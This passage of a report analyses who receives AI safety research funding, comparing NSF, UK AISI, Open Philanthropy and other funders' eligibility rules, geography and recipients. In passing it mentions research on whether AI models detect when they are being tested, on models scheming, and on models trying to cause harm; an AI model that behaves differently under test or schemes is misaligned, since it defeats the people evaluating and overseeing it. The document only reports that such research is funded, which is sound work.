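The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) did not break the awards down by type of recipient when it announced them. It gave three projects as examples. LawZero, a Canadian nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led one, economists at Yale and MIT led another, and two researchers at Stanford led the third. Stanford won at least one more grant, for the engineering professor Ben Van Roy, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, won enough to pay five full-time researchers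 for two years, who are studying whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them. All four of CIFAR's Canadian projects also went to professors.

The recipients who have announced their grants are therefore mostly professors, along with one nonprofit and one research institute. These announcements probably overstate the universities' share, because university press offices write up every grant, while a start-up may have no reason to mention one.

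Open Philanthropy could fund almost anyone, but some of its largest early grants still went to universities. It gave $55 million in 2019 to set up the Georgetown policy centre that now runs ETO, and about $17 million in two grants to the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Its published grants also went to nonprofits, including $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit, and about $20 million to Redwood Research in Berkeley in 2021 and 2022.

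The published list can also mislead readers about who did the work. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit, helps Coefficient Giving administer grants, manages expenses for 26 research groups and pays living stipends to some researchers, according to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research*. A grant to that nonprofit may therefore support a doctoral student or someone working alone. The Long-Term Future Fund's list, by contrast, names many individuals and what they planned to do, but it doesn't show how many of them still work on AI safety.

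The AI Safety Fund's rules fall between those of NSF and the philanthropies, because applicants need an affiliation but it can be with many kinds of organisation. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients that shared more than $5 million. They include the California Institute of Technology, a company, and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs of scheming. NSF's 11 projects did not include such a mix of organisations.

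### Open Philanthropy's $5 million under NSF's rules

Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million, a quarter of the planned budget for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, to distribute to researchers under NSF's rules. Open Philanthropy was also funding AI safety research directly, under much looser rules. Comparing the two groups of recipients comes closest to testing how eligibility rules affect who gets funded.

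NSF's money went to universities across 13 states, while Open Philanthropy's direct grants also went to young nonprofits, many of them around San Francisco Bay. The rule on legal form can't fully explain the difference, because NSF's programme was also open to American research nonprofits. An organisation such as Redwood Research could probably have applied if it had completed the registration.

Chance could explain the absence of nonprofits only if few of the strong proposals came from nonprofits. If NSF picked at random from the proposals good enough to fund, and one in four of those came from a nonprofit, the chance of all 11 awards going to universities would be about 4%. If one in ten did, the chance would be about 31%. NSF keeps unsuccessful proposals confidential, so outsiders don't know how many nonprofits applied.

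An eligible nonprofit can still have good reasons not to apply. NSF normally pays for no more than two months of a senior researcher's salary each year, because it assumes that a university pays the rest. A professor can lead a project on those terms, but a researcher at a nonprofit would have to justify an exception or raise the other ten months' pay elsewhere. This limit may have deterred more nonprofits than the eligibility rules did.

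The subject of the research is probably the most serious of the comparison's other problems. NSF required precise safety guarantees and wanted rigorous evidence for them, either from mathematical proof or from analysis backed by experiments. This suits engineers who work on robots, vehicles and power grids, and only two of the 11 projects are clearly about generative AI. In February 2025, NSF's grantees met at a workshop meant to "broaden the scope of SLES" by discussing safety as machine learning researchers study it, according to ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*. Since the organisers wanted a broader scope, the programme had probably drawn from a different community.

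The reviewers also differed. NSF relies heavily on panels of outside experts, most of them academics, while Open Philanthropy's own staff choose its grantees and often know the nonprofits well. These two groups might fund different applicants even if they reviewed the same applications.

Open Philanthropy also had little reason to pay NSF to find people it could already fund itself. If it made the grant to reach engineers it didn't usually fund, the recipients were bound to differ from its other grantees, and that difference shows that the plan worked. Its money was mixed with NSF's, so nobody can say which projects would have gone unfunded without Open Philanthropy's share.

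The comparison suggests that when a philanthropy sends money through NSF, it reaches different people, in different places, working on different problems. The rules on who may apply are one cause of these differences, but probably not the largest.

### What else could explain the pattern

The amount of money on offer is an alternative explanation for who works in the field, but for alignment research in the narrow sense, the gap between public and philanthropic funding was smaller than people tend to assume. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy, which is also Transformer's main funder, spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. NSF's programme and the Alignment Project each started with about $20 million.

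But Coefficient's own total for 2024, which also covers security and field-building, was $168 million. If both figures are right, narrow alignment research made up about 7% of it. Public programmes spent comparable sums on research projects but very little on creating organisations or training people outside universities. Differences in what funders pay for may matter more than differences in who can apply.

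Salaries matter too. An experienced researcher at a leading AI company can earn several hundred thousand dollars a year, including shares, which universities and most nonprofits can't match. Even if the ELLIS Institute received the Alignment Project's usual maximum of £1 million, it would have £100,000 a year for each of its five researchers, to cover salaries and all other costs. High pay helps to explain why companies employ over a quarter of the technical staff in the headcount. It doesn't explain why nonprofits have more people than university groups, since companies recruit from both. Nonprofits may have a slight advantage over universities because they are freer to raise salaries for people they want to keep.

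Research topic affects where people work even when they have a choice of funders. Of the 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences since 2019, 657 were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), nine were about control (keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it is trying to), and five were about "model organisms" (models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the results). Researchers at nonprofits and companies do a lot of the work on control and model organisms, and often publish it on their own websites. A doctoral student who needs conference papers to get an academic job has a good reason to choose interpretability, whoever is paying. Her university may also be unable to give her the computing power that control experiments need.

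The location of the AI companies explains much of the clustering. Ten nonprofits in Berkeley and San Francisco have about 127 of the 263 nonprofit staff in the headcount, and two more in London have 29. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind is headquartered in London. A nonprofit that wants to test unreleased models or hire former company researchers has a practical reason to be near them. Start-ups that rely on investors make the same choice. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and had about 29 staff, is in San Francisco, and Conjecture is in London, though both could have set up almost anywhere under their investors' rules.

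Funders' preferences are harder to separate from their rules, because a funder writes its rules to attract the applicants it wants. If nearly all of Schmidt Sciences' grantees are academics, for example, that results from its preference for academic research, which it has written into a rule.

Public funders have preferences too, and the people they trust also come from a small field. The UK AI Security Institute lists seven expert advisers who guide the Alignment Project's research focus. Five are professors, one runs Redwood Research, and one is a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind. Bengio is among the professors, and LawZero, which he founded, won a grant. UK AISI used expert reviewers and a moderation board to judge the proposals, and its announcement doesn't suggest that he took part in the decision. Still, although the programme was open to the whole world, its advisers and some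 of its grant recipients came from a group of people who already knew each other.

The order in which funders arrived may explain more than any of these. Of the 31 nonprofits and small groups in the headcount, 20 started by the end of 2023, and they have about 80% of the staff. NSF named its first Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grantees late that year, and UK AISI had not yet opened a grant programme. So the core of the field formed while philanthropies were almost the only funders looking specifically for AI safety work. The 80% partly reflects age, since newer organisations have had less time to hire.

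Even so, eligibility rules probably don't explain why governments funded so little AI safety work early on. Few politicians worried about advanced AI before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so even a government with the most generous terms for funding individuals in 2021 could still have spent nothing on AI safety.

Philanthropies gained an advantage by funding the field early, and they could do so partly because they had fewer rules to satisfy. A philanthropy can back a three-person group within weeks of deciding that a problem matters, while a public agency has to set up a programme first. The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, for example, took most of 2023 to go from announcement to first awards.

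### How much credit the philanthropic rules deserve

Supporters of philanthropic funding say its rules produced the field's nonprofits, its training programmes, and its concentration in a few cities. The evidence for these claims is uneven.

The rules partly explain which nonprofits work in the field. A group with no accounts, audit history or track record would have struggled to get money from NSF in 2021, and several groups like that now employ dozens of people. But they needed more than open eligibility. Redwood Research's early grants were for general support, so it could spend them on rent, hiring and changes of plan. If NSF had allowed every new nonprofit to apply but still reimbursed only project costs, many would have needed another funder to cover their running costs.

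The claim that funding rules explain who works in the field is strongest for training programmes, since public research agencies rarely fund them outside universities. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, about twice the 2025 headcount. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Philanthropies pay for much of this training.

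It is less clear how much the programmes changed who works in the field. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and 10% founded AI safety organisations. But a programme this selective will choose people who were already likely to succeed, and some of them would have entered the field without it. There are also too many fellows for most of them to get jobs at the existing nonprofits. Many will presumably go to companies, universities or other fields, where the eligibility rules for AI safety grants matter much less.

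There is little support for the claim that the funding rules concentrated the field in San Francisco and London. The AI companies would probably have drawn safety nonprofits to those cities under any rules. Philanthropies reinforced the pattern by paying for shared offices and in-person programmes there, though they also paid for bootcamps around the world. They funded the offices and programmes because they believed researchers learn faster when they work near each other, and a public agency could have acted on the same belief.

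Defenders of the public rules also say their programmes support more university research and spread it more widely. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems did spread its grants within the United States, reaching Nebraska, South Carolina and Georgia, but none of its money went abroad. The Alignment Project's winners came from fewer than a fifth of the countries with applicants. That may reflect where the best proposals were, but opening a programme to the world doesn't guarantee a wide spread of grants.

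Much of the field's geographical spread has happened without public or philanthropic AI safety funders. By ETO's count, the number of AI safety articles from Indian organisations grew by 1,481% between 2019 and 2024, and the number from Chinese organisations by 365%, compared with 66% for American ones. India started from a low base, and ETO's broad definition includes plenty of ordinary research on reliable software. China and India are among the countries where foreign philanthropies find it hardest to fund anyone, and the American and British programmes had barely begun by 2024, so Chinese and Indian researchers seem to have relied on their universities, employers and national funders. The rules of these funding sources are rarely discussed in debates about AI safety grants.
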